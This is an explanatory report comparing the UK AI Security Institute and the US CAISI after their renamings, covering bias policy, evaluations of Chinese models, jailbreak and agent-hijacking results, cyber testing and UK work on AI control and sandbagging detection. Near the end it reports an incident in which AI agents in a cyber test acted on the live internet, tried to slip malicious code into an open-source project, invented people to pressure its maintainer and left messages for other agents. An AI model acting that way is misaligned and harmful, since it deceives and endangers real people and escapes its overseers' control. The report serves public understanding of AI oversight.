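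The institute's international work changed most in purpose. In May 2024 Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had promised a network of safety institutes to share research, naming the UK, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union's AI Office as partners. She wanted the rules for AI to come from societies that uphold "human rights, safety, and trust", according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Lutnick instead told the center to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. A testing body can do both jobs, but foreign governments might trust its findings less if it also argues against their laws. The House Science Committee briefing's summary of Lutnick's tasks omitted this instruction but kept the aim of dominating international standards.

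A week after the announcement, slides by NIST (2025) confirmed that the center would remain inside the agency and work with its existing AI programmes. Lutnick said the center would also work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The slides listed an acting director for NIST and acting officials in six other posts, including the head of the office that coordinates standards. NIST therefore lacked permanent leaders in these posts as it took on the ambitious task in international standards that Lutnick had given it.

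### "Under the guise of national security"

Lutnick justified the change by claiming that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He did not name any rule, company or censored speech.

The US institute could not compel anyone, and neither can its successor. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, from the law firm Steptoe, notes that the center "is not empowered to publish regulations".

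Biden's 2023 order better fits the complaint that regulation had limited innovators "for far too long", because it imposed reporting requirements on developers. But Trump had dismantled that framework within hours of taking office, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) noted, so changing the institute in June did not free developers from it. In July the administration itself made a more modest accusation, that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which concerns rules that might have come later rather than rules already in force.

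The word "censorship" is harder to match with anything the institute did. Lutnick may have meant the tests for bias and the guidance on harassment, since a government that measures such things could press companies to restrict what their models say. The word "guise" has some basis, because Biden had placed these tasks in a national security memorandum. But he openly described them as matters of human rights, civil rights and societal risk, not of weapons or espionage, and he included freedom of expression among the rights that the tests should protect.

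In the next sentence of his statement, Lutnick said that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". This is consistent if he objected only to false appeals to national security, but he did not say how to tell a false appeal from a genuine one, apart from using the undefined word "demonstrable". He also assigned the center the same cyber, biological and chemical risks that Biden had treated as national security matters, so the two administrations agreed about what national security required on the main part of the institute's testing.

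Trade journalists interpreted the announcement differently. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the new name "notably does not feature safety" but that Lutnick had indicated he would not abandon safety concerns. Broadband Breakfast described a turn towards national security and deregulation, which it connected with a proposed ten-year moratorium on new state AI laws. The functions Lutnick set out support both readings, since they combine security tests in the US with a campaign against regulation abroad.

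### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

The plan that Trump had ordered in January appeared on 23 July. In the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), his advisers gave the center a much longer list of work than Lutnick had. It was to lead in four areas:

- Testing frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers and expert agencies. These risks include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
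- Assessing adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other malign behaviour, and comparing them with American systems. The wording closely follows Lutnick's statement.
- Studying advanced Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and publishing the results where appropriate.
- Holding meetings at least twice a year at which federal agencies and researchers could share what they had learned about building evaluations.

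The first of these added nuclear risk to the earlier remit. Biden had left that risk to the Department of Energy, but Trump's advisers put the center in charge of an evaluation programme that included it, in collaboration with agencies that had the relevant expertise.

The third task is in tension with Lutnick's attack on censorship. Seven weeks after that attack, the White House asked a government laboratory to judge the political content of AI outputs. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to expose censorship by a foreign government, and the task was limited to Chinese models. Even so, the center's work again included content, with concern about political slant replacing the Biden administration's concern about discrimination. In the same plan, the White House told NIST to remove several subjects, including misinformation, from its risk framework.

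In other areas the center was to support larger agencies. It would help develop standards for highly secure data centers, advise the intelligence agencies on a standard for AI assurance, and work with them to gather information about foreign AI projects. It would also help companies protect their models from hackers and insiders. Its work on AI failures included standards for incident response teams. Cybersecurity officials were to revise their emergency guides to have heads of security consult the center.

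One of these supporting tasks returned loss of control, which Lutnick had omitted, to the center's work, though without the word "safety" or Biden's term "system autonomy". The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder, was to lead a programme with the center on interpretability, AI control and robustness against attack. The House Science Committee explained interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, and control as ensuring that they "remain in human control". Researchers have long treated both as part of AI safety. The White House justified the programme in military terms, arguing that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence when lives are at stake.

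All of these tasks were recommendations, and the White House attached no money to them. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on testing frontier models but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Axios had similarly argued before the renaming that NIST's resources would reveal more about the administration's priorities than a name would.

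The plan was also less hostile to regulation than Lutnick's statement. It suggested that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Steptoe therefore concluded that the center's evaluations could eventually lead to new rules, even though the center cannot write them.

### Security in London, innovation in Washington

Lutnick's name for the center contains neither "safety" nor the British replacement, "security". Going by his list of functions alone, which is mostly about security, "Center for AI Security" would have described the work better. He did not explain why he avoided that name, but one practical obstacle was that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic espionage, already had an AI Security Center. Biden's memorandum had assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA's center.

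"Standards" describes what NIST has always produced, and "innovation" describes a goal. The public could not learn from either word that the center tests whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The British name at least refers to danger, while the American one could belong to an office that promotes new products. Lutnick partly presented the center that way when he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation".

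The two governments also described their changes in nearly opposite ways. Kyle promised continuity while adding a new team, and Lutnick announced a break with the past while keeping most of the institute's functions. Kyle had reason to reassure researchers and companies that worked with the institute, while Lutnick was presenting the Biden administration's institute as the Trump administration's creation. Their statements therefore exaggerate the difference between the two renamings. The institutes differ more in their work. Only the British kept loss of control among the stated risks from the start, and only the Americans asked their testing body to oppose other countries' regulations.

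## What happened to work on bias and other content harms?

The UK institute stopped focusing on bias in February 2025 but continued to work on some other content harms, including child abuse imagery. In the United States, the main changes came from separate instructions rather than the institute's renaming. NIST removed "AI fairness" from its agreements with research partners, the White House ordered several subjects cut from NIST's risk framework, and Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy AI that he considered ideologically biased. The renamed US center then began to measure how often AI models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims.

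### How much work was there to lose?

Bias and misinformation were probably a small part of both institutes' work before 2025. The UK institute had at least begun to address them by hiring a research director for its societal work and offering grants to study bias in particular uses of AI, such as transport. When the government announced the new remit, it did not name any project that would close, so the size of the loss is hard to judge.

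In the United States, a part of NIST outside the AI Safety Institute did most of the agency's visible work on bias. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory leads the agency's voluntary framework for AI risk, according to the overview page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is older than the institute, and NIST added a companion guide to the risks of generative AI in July 2024.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI systems, which include being safe, secure, transparent and "fair with their harmful biases managed". It also warns that AI systems without proper controls can make inequitable outcomes worse for individuals and communities.

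By contrast, the NIST news page for the institute and the center does not mention bias in its summaries of the institute's own work from before 2025. That work included draft guidance for developers, joint tests with the UK institute and an international meeting in San Francisco. The page is not a full list of publications, but the omission fits the institute's original remit, in which discrimination was mainly a subject for guidance. Biden did not ask the institute to test for bias until October 2024, three months before he left office.

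The institute's consortium of outside organisations may have done more, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST did not publish records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. It is therefore unclear how much work its members did on fairness.

### What the UK government excluded

In its press release of 14 February 2025, the UK government ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech" without defining either term. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would also stop focusing on "the AI-fueled spread of disinformation", which the government had not said. The government's release also quoted Kyle promising to protect citizens from people who would use AI against Britain's "institutions, democratic values, and way of life", a description that would fit a foreign disinformation campaign.

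Fortune's mistake is understandable, because labelling a political claim as disinformation also means judging someone's speech. An institute that wanted to stay out of arguments about free speech might therefore avoid disinformation too, even though its ministers had not told it to.

The institute did not abandon research on how AI affects society. A later job advert for its Societal Resilience team listed topics that would cover questions such as whether chatbots can change people's political opinions, or whether lonely users come to depend on them emotionally. The advert shows only what the team planned to study, but it suggests the exclusion was narrower than many headlines implied. The criminal misuse team also took on AI-generated images of child abuse, which the founding paper had not named in its four areas for testing.

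The exclusion mainly affected research on whether AI treats groups of people unfairly. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told The Independent he was troubled that attention to "bias in AI applications" had been explicitly cut from the UK institute's scope (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He argued that a narrower approach could neglect a range of harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute, and that it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology.

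Birtwistle's argument about public opinion directly challenges the government's case. Kyle had argued that people and businesses will adopt AI only if they trust it. If so, unfair AI decisions about benefits or job applications could damage that trust as much as cyberattacks could, and they probably affect more people in their daily lives.

His assumption that this institute was the right place for the work is the weaker part of his case. He was concerned about AI applications, but the institute mostly tests general-purpose models. The same model might treat people fairly when it summarises medical notes and unfairly when it ranks job applicants, so testing only the model would miss some of the problem. The institute's grant scheme had started to address this by funding research on particular uses of AI, so the exclusion is a greater loss than the institute's model testing alone would suggest.

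Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, told The Independent that the change was a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that if the government ignored the question of what AI models are trained on, the largest internet platforms would decide it themselves. The press release did not mention training data, but Dudfield had some reason to worry, because the institute's original research plans included a possible project on finding bias in such data.

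Ten days after the renaming, Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Birtwistle had doubted that the government still had a plan, and Kyle's answer suggested that it had some plan. However, supporting new ways of tackling bias does not replace independent testing. Kyle's department also no longer exists, so his answer does not show which ministry is now responsible.

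Other British bodies can act against discrimination by AI. The Equality Act 2010 bans employers, service providers and public authorities from discriminating, whether a person or a computer makes the decision, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces it in Great Britain. The data protection regulator can intervene when an organisation uses personal data unfairly. These powers mostly matter once an organisation has started using a system on real people, so they do not replace a laboratory that looks for bias in a model before release.

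### New terms for American research partners

The first reported change in the United States came in early March 2025, three months before the renaming. NIST sent members of the institute's consortium an updated cooperative research and development agreement, the contract under which outside organisations work with a federal laboratory. Biometric Update, relaying earlier press reports, wrote that NIST had told these partners to remove all references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The publication linked the instruction to Trump's January order against "ideological bias" in AI.

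In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their partners. She described this as a source of tension for an agency that had long protected its apolitical reputation.

If the reports are accurate, NIST was removing "AI safety" from its agreements in March, but a press release drafted in May still had "Safety" in the center's proposed name. NIST may have moved faster than officials elsewhere in the Commerce Department, or those officials may have disagreed about the word.

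The effect of the new agreements on research is less clear. The agreements apply to joint work with NIST, so a university could still study fairness on its own. But partners who want access to a government laboratory have a reason to choose projects that match its stated objectives. None of the reports identifies a study that a partner cancelled or changed because of the new terms.

A year later, bias was openly on the consortium's agenda again. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, invited new members and set up six task groups, according to FedScoop. It asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes. One task group covers "bias and limitations of generative tools" and another covers risks and impacts. NIST was still willing to use the word "bias", but the word can mean unfair treatment of women or ethnic minorities, political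 slant, or statistical errors, and the task group might study any of these.

### The unfinished revision of the risk framework

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House gave NIST a more specific instruction to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the risk framework. The center had not written the framework, but many companies use it as a guide.

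NIST was slow to carry out this instruction. In slides for an advisory committee on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its future products. In August 2026, more than a year after the instruction, its website still had the original text on harmful bias, below a notice that a revised version was in progress.

The effect will depend on how literally NIST reads the instruction. The framework's executive summary discusses equitable outcomes and harm to the planet, but it contains none of the three phrases that the White House singled out. NIST could delete only those phrases and leave the passage on harmful bias untouched, but if it took "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" to mean any concern with how AI treats different groups, it would have to remove one of the framework's basic characteristics of trustworthy AI.

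Industry groups have asked for the smaller change. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Commerce Department on 13 February 2026. They described the department as preparing "targeted modifications" and urged it to preserve the core structure and functions of the AI risk management framework. In the original text, that core consists of governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks.

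In their letter, the associations argued that the framework gives companies a "common language" for discussing AI risks and is flexible enough to use across different states and countries. They added that many companies had invested heavily in putting it into practice. They did not specifically defend the passages on bias or misinformation, so NIST could grant their request and still remove those passages.

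Because the framework is voluntary, companies may continue to test for bias whatever the new version contains. But smaller organisations often rely on a government checklist to decide which risks to consider. If NIST removes a subject from the list, these organisations may never test for it.

### The order on "woke AI"

Trump used government purchasing to put more direct pressure on developers. On 23 July 2025, the day of the Action Plan, he signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Michigan Public (2025), a public radio broadcaster, reported that the order bans federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias. The order's examples of such bias include DEI, critical race theory (an academic approach to studying racism in laws and institutions) and "transgenderism". Trump said the government would deal only with AI that "pursues truth,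 fairness and strict impartiality".

A government can reasonably refuse to buy a chatbot that gives its staff slanted answers, and refusing does not stop anyone from selling it to the public. The order's idea of impartiality is harder to defend, because the examples Michigan Public listed all come from ideas that American conservatives oppose. They would not seem to cover a model with a conservative slant.

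The digital rights group EFF (2025) accused the administration of trying to "strong-arm AI companies" into following its ideology. It also warned that the White House was targeting measures meant to reduce racist and sexist content, a problem that developers had struggled with for more than a decade. For example, a company might train its model not to assume that every doctor is a man, which the company would consider correcting an error but a federal buyer might consider ideology. Companies often sell the same model to many customers, so a change they make to win government contracts could also reach the public.

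In the accounts by Michigan Public and EFF, the order did not give the center the job of deciding which American models are "woke". The center has since signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI at the procurement stage. The agreement would be a convenient way to introduce tests for political slant, but there is no evidence so far that the center runs such tests on American products.

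### The DeepSeek evaluation

The center did measure political content in Chinese models, in an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that it published on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, some public and others that the center had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

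Most of the evaluation concerned performance, cost and security. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's list prices were lower, but the advantage disappeared once the testers counted retries and other extra steps. The gaps in security were much larger than the gaps in performance.

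| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | Best model (V3.1) trails | Best model solves over 20% more tasks |
| Complying with openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Following an attacker's instructions instead of the user's | 12 times as likely (R1-0528) | Comparison group |
| Repeating misleading party talking points | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese (V3.1) | 2–3% |

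A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. In the test of attackers' instructions, the models worked as agents, which can take actions such as sending emails. In a simulated environment, agents that followed the attackers' instructions sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. The center used R1-0528 for both security comparisons because it was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the others would presumably have done worse.

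The political content test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. NIST's headline result, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated, was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models did. According to percentages reported by TechRepublic, V3.1 repeated misleading talking points at least four times as often as American models in Chinese, but only about twice as often in English. Even in Chinese, it did so in only about one answer in eight.

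Those figures also contradict iHLS's claim that DeepSeek's answers "consistently reflected" party narratives in both languages. A rate of 5% in English is measurable but far from consistent. According to the same article, NIST described the results as preliminary and limited to specific testing conditions.

The finding is useful to users because it suggests that the slant comes from the model itself. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, and TechRepublic noted that they run locally. A developer who installed one on a private server, with no connection to DeepSeek's website, could therefore still get the slanted answers. That matters to a company planning to build a news or education product on the model.

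The test's main problem is that it covers only one government's claims. A model would gain no points for repeating misleading statements by American officials, so the results can show that DeepSeek's models are more aligned with the Chinese Communist Party but not that American models are politically neutral. The testers also had to judge which narratives were inaccurate or misleading. The facts are clear on many questions about Chinese history, but such judgements are more contestable than whether malicious code works.

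Lutnick said the evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", although the center had tested the models of a single Chinese company, DeepSeek. The security results justify caution about those models, particularly when they are used as agents, but they do not show that a French or Canadian model would be dangerous, and Lutnick offered no other evidence that it would.

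In late 2025, the center developed the political measure further in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It gave each model a "CCP alignment score", the percentage of party talking points that an answer agreed with, averaged across questions. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and its score was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. These figures are not comparable with those from September because the center had expanded its set of questions.

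CAISI called this score a measure of censorship, but it could understate censorship, depending on how the testers treated refusals. A model that declined every question about the Tiananmen Square protests would be heavily censored, yet it might agree with few propaganda talking points.

Political content may not be a permanent part of the center's evaluations. In July 2026, the center evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its stated aim was to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and did not include censorship or party narratives (CAISI, 2026).

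### Did the government redirect its judgement of content?

One interpretation of these changes is that the Trump administration still judged what AI systems say, but by different standards. This interpretation fits the administration as a whole quite well. Trump attacked efforts to reduce one kind of bias while ordering agencies to avoid another, and in the Action Plan the White House made a similar distinction between misinformation and Chinese propaganda.

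The idea that work on content was redirected fits the center less well, because the institute's known output before 2025 was mostly about dangerous capabilities. The center's tests of Chinese Communist Party narratives were closer to a new activity than a replacement for an old one. Saying that it replaced tests for racial bias with tests for Chinese propaganda probably overstates how much testing for racial bias it had done.

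NIST also kept some of its older work on content. In the March 2026 slides, the Information Technology Laboratory still listed a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which helps organisations judge the positive and negative effects of the systems they use. The laboratory was also running evaluations of generative AI that covered deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

The Action Plan even encouraged some of this work, recommending that NIST consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, a programme for evaluating deepfakes, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. NIST planned to consult forensic experts at the Secret Service and release a first set of tools and test data in September 2026. It wanted examiners to assess suspected deepfakes consistently, using tools reliable enough for court.

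The British government gave its institute no comparable political task, and Kyle's exclusion of free speech would make it awkward for the institute's scientists to score models' political opinions. But both governments found it easier to support work on content that they could connect with crime or national security. British officials kept work on child abuse imagery and fraud, while the Americans kept work on deepfake evidence and added foreign propaganda. Research on unfair treatment of women or ethnic minorities had no such connection and lost official support in both countries.

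## Did the technical work change with the names?

Both bodies still test AI models for the same dangers as in 2024, mainly whether the models can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. The UK institute also expanded its research on AI systems that escape human control, although some journalists had taken the 2025 announcement to mean it would do less of this work. The US center's published work changed more, and much of it now compares Chinese models with American ones or develops standards to help businesses adopt AI agents.

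### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024, when both institutes still had "Safety" in their names, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The Claude tests covered biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The o1 tests covered the same subjects except safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Neither set of tests dealt with bias or misinformation.

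The institutes ran separate tests and compared each new model with several older ones. The table lists the published scores beside the best score of any older model.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cybersecurity challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
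| US: improving a machine learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the machine learning test, 100% represented the greatest improvement humans had achieved. Neither new model was far ahead of the older ones overall. The clearest advance was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model had solved.

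Only the US institute published results for biology. Claude scored well below human experts on most of the biology question sets, but sometimes beat the experts when testers gave it specialist software. Both institutes could usually get past Claude's safeguards, and the US institute needed only publicly available jailbreaks.

The institutes' choice of subjects is a better measure of what the renamings did than a comparison of scores from 2024 and 2026, because scores differed even between tests a month apart. In November 2024, no model in the comparison scored above 36% on the British apprentice-level challenges. In December, one of the same models scored 46% on a set of challenges that NIST described identically. In the American machine learning test, Claude scored 57% in November, but the best score in a group that included Claude was 49% in December. NIST did not explain these differences.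 One possible cause is a change to the software that lets a model act as an agent, which the institutes had adjusted to cope with faults in the version of o1 they received.

The US institute was already working closely with the security agencies when it tested o1. Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with its cyber tests, and experts from the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped with its biology tests.

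### What each body published

The next table groups the two bodies' main public outputs by subject. Most entries come from *Updates on AISI's work*, the UK institute's index of its posts, and from NIST's news page for the US body.

| Subject | UK, before February 2025 | UK, since then | US, before June 2025 | US, since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tests of leading models from May 2024 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Joint tests | Tests of Chinese models, one of them with the UK |
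| Chemistry and biology | Tests from May 2024, some results withheld | Two studies of biological AI tools | Biology questions in the joint tests | A chemistry benchmark |
| Safeguards | Jailbreak tests, principles for evaluating safeguards | Stronger automated attacks, joint work with developers | Jailbreak tests of Claude | Tests of Chinese models' safeguards |
| Loss of control and alignment | Plans and templates for safety arguments | Tests for self-replication and sabotage, grants for alignment research | AI development tasks in the joint tests | No dedicated evaluation listed |
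| Standards and methods | Free testing software | Statistical tools, an engineering guide | Draft guidance for developers | Standards for AI agents, guidance on statistics and monitoring |

Such lists show what the two bodies chose to publish but not how they divided their time, because a one-line entry might represent a week's work or a year's.

### Cyberattacks

Cyber testing became much more ambitious under the new names. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, reported that the institute had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, the hardest of which required roughly professional skill. The institute had found that automated tests often failed to show the full extent of a model's abilities, so it also had specialists work with the models directly. It planned to add cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack instead of solving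 one puzzle.

By early 2026 the institute had tested seven models on two such ranges. That spring it reported a significant improvement by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks. The institute also found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months.

In July 2026 the British and American bodies, by then renamed the AI Security Institute and CAISI, again tested a model together, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A week after the model's release, they published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used an imitation corporate network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

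| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 |
| Chrome flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | Not given | 20 on average |

The imitation network had no defenders and had a route built in for the attacker. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone gave it a way in, which is much easier than breaking into a well-protected bank.

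The joint work was narrower than in 2024, covering one subject instead of three or four. This time the model was Chinese and already on the market. The testers called their results preliminary and said that the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited their choice of cyber tests, so this quick check cannot fairly be compared with the longer tests of 2024. However, it shows that the two bodies could still run tests together after both had dropped "Safety" from their names.

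The new names probably had little to do with the growth in cyber testing. In 2024 the best models failed most of the separate puzzles, so testers would have learned very little from setting them a full attack. By 2026 some models could complete a full attack, so any competent testing body would have had to make its tests harder.

### Biology, chemistry and safeguards

Biology is the hardest subject to compare, because the UK institute has kept much of its biology work secret under both names. It did not publish its biology findings from the joint tests, and in the 2025 agenda it declined to give details of its work on "dual-use science", meaning research that can be used for good or harm.

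The institute published more studies in October 2026. In one, it found that removing risky material from the data used to train open protein models worked as a safeguard, but that further training might undo the protection. In another, it tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such tools protects the public less than developers might hope.

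The US institute's work on chemistry continued through two name changes. In February 2025, it announced a partnership with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models. The first result, a benchmark called DualChem, appeared after the institute had been renamed CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's head of policy said the company had asked the government which national security area to begin with, and the government chose chemistry.

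DualChem consists of 600 questions that a chemist might ask for good or bad reasons. It is meant to measure how much a model would help a novice and where its safeguards fall short. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly.

More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. These figures come from Scale, which would like to build similar tests for the government in other fields, so an independent check would be valuable.

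The UK institute has a stronger public record on safeguards than CAISI. Its researchers tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to block dangerous requests. They also created AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for AI agents, and found leading models "surprisingly compliant" even without a jailbreak. In July 2026, Transformer reported that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI.

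The center's published tests of safeguards since June 2025 concern Chinese models, including DeepSeek's in September 2025 and Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Outsiders have little evidence that the center is protecting the public by finding weaknesses in American models, though it may have reported flaws privately or in classified form.

### Harm without a human attacker

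After its renaming, the UK institute continued to study systems that could cause harm by themselves, as Kyle had promised in Munich. In August 2024, before the renaming, it announced a series of "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, with a focus on loss of control. A week after the renaming, it still listed "autonomous capabilities" on its website among the risks it tested for. By 11 March 2025 it had published its approach to finding technical solutions for misuse and loss of control.

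The research agenda that followed in May covered the subject at length. One team studies whether AI systems could get around the controls that developers place on them, and whether they are inclined to try. It adapted techniques from nuclear power and aviation to map the risks. It had also built a benchmark of 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet.

Two other teams work on remedies. The control team looks for ways to keep a system from doing damage even if its goals differ from its operators' goals, for example by having another AI model monitor it. The alignment team wants to build systems that do not try to cause harm, and began with how to keep them honest as they become more capable than people. In a separate account of its plans, the UK AISI alignment team described its concern as systems that could cause "egregious harm" and "are not under human control",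 a description that does not require a human attacker.

The institute turned much of this agenda into published tests. In November 2025 it reported on examining three Claude models for misalignment, and in April 2026 on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It also compared ten ways of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, devotes a chapter to loss of control, including results on simplified versions of self-replication and of AI research done by AI.

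The UK institute also raised money for outside researchers. Its Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million for work on making advanced AI systems act as people intend. The fund started at £15 million, according to the government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*. The institute announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that by February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million and the first 60 projects had received support. OpenAI and Microsoft were among the new backers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

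The institute had expected to reopen applications to the programme in summer 2026, but by August UK AISI's website *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as "unlikely" and said the institute would offer other academic grants instead.

The new name did affect how the institute describes this research. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI asks applicants how to stop AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security", and how to design systems that would not attempt them. These are standard AI control and alignment questions, phrased in terms of national security. The wording may make the research easier to defend inside a government that prioritises security. It does not seem to have narrowed the research, and the same page still refers to "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems".

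The strongest evidence came from an accident during a cyber evaluation. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

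In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. Even so, the behaviour was more severe than the institute had anticipated, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

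The institute gave several reasons for caution. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the test conditions differed from those of public use. Errors in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means in some runs, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that problem. It was also unclear when the agents knew they were dealing with the real world and not a fictional test. The one-in-five figure therefore describes one unusual exercise and cannot be applied to everyday use.

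The incident matters to the question of the name because the test was designed to measure what a model could do for a human attacker, but no human had ordered the attacks that occurred. UK AISI concluded that harm can come from capable agents exceeding their authority as well as from people who misuse them. A security test had uncovered a safety failure, and the institute treated it as part of its job. It followed up in October with a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. In September it had reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

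The US center has published far less about loss of control. Its closest work in 2024 was testing whether models could improve other AI models, and NIST's news page lists no later evaluation that focuses mainly on systems escaping control. The White House's 2025 action plan did give the center a supporting role in AI control research, and in July 2026 the center's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI. The center has the expertise, so publishing less may not mean that its staff are uninterested.

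### Chinese models and American standards

The US center, CAISI, now uses its published evaluations partly to compare models from different countries. After its DeepSeek report of September 2025, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on one set of cyber challenges, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI also counted downloads in the first month after release, when Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many as DeepSeek R1 and fewer than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. These counts follow from Lutnick's instruction to track the adoption of foreign AI and are useful for understanding the market, but they don't show whether the model is dangerous.

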